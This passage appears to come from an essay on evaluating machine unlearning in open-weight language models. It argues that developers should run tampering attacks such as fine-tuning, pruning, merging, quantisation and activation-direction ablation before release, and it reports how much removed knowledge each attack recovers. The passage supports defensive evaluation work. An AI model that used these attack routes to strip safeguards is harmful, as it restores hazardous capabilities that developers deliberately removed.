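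If a weak method is wrongly labeled resistant in a comparison of unlearning methods, other researchers may build on it. They may find the mistake later, but a published comparison should still attack every method, preferably at several strengths. Chen and colleagues did this for RMU and FRP and compared versions with similar utility. With 10% of TOFU removed and utility near 0.52, RMU regained 0.304 and FRP 0.156 under the combined attack. FRAG could at best have predicted which method would regain less, and readers need the amounts to decide whether FRP's extra resistance is worth having.

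Once developers release a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to fix safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The developer is also deciding whether to release only one model, so screening saves little. Eight half-hour attacks on a billion-parameter model take four hours. Attacks on larger models cost more, for developers and attackers alike. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer who can afford to train and release a model can usually afford such attacks, so a high FRAG is a poor reason to skip them.

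Casper and colleagues consider tampering evaluations necessary to fully assess an open-weight model's risks, but they don't offer a standard list of attacks or a pass mark. Testing every possible attack is impractical, and researchers don't yet know which attacks are essential and which are redundant. The results of Che and colleagues suggest choosing attacks that work in different ways. They used the results of four attacks to predict how well the most effective prompt attack would do. The correlation was 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks.

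Fine-tuning is only one way to recover unlearned knowledge. Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging a model with another and reducing the precision of its weights among the changes that can weaken safeguards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an attack that removes certain directions from the model's internal activations without changing its weights. The attack brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. A score designed to predict relearning may predict the effects of fine-tuning accurately and still miss a weakness of this kind.

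Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation, for gpt-oss, though the others may have run tests without publishing them. None of the ten mentioned a staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access to a model and watches how people use it. A staged release would leave time to attack the model while the developer can still withdraw it.
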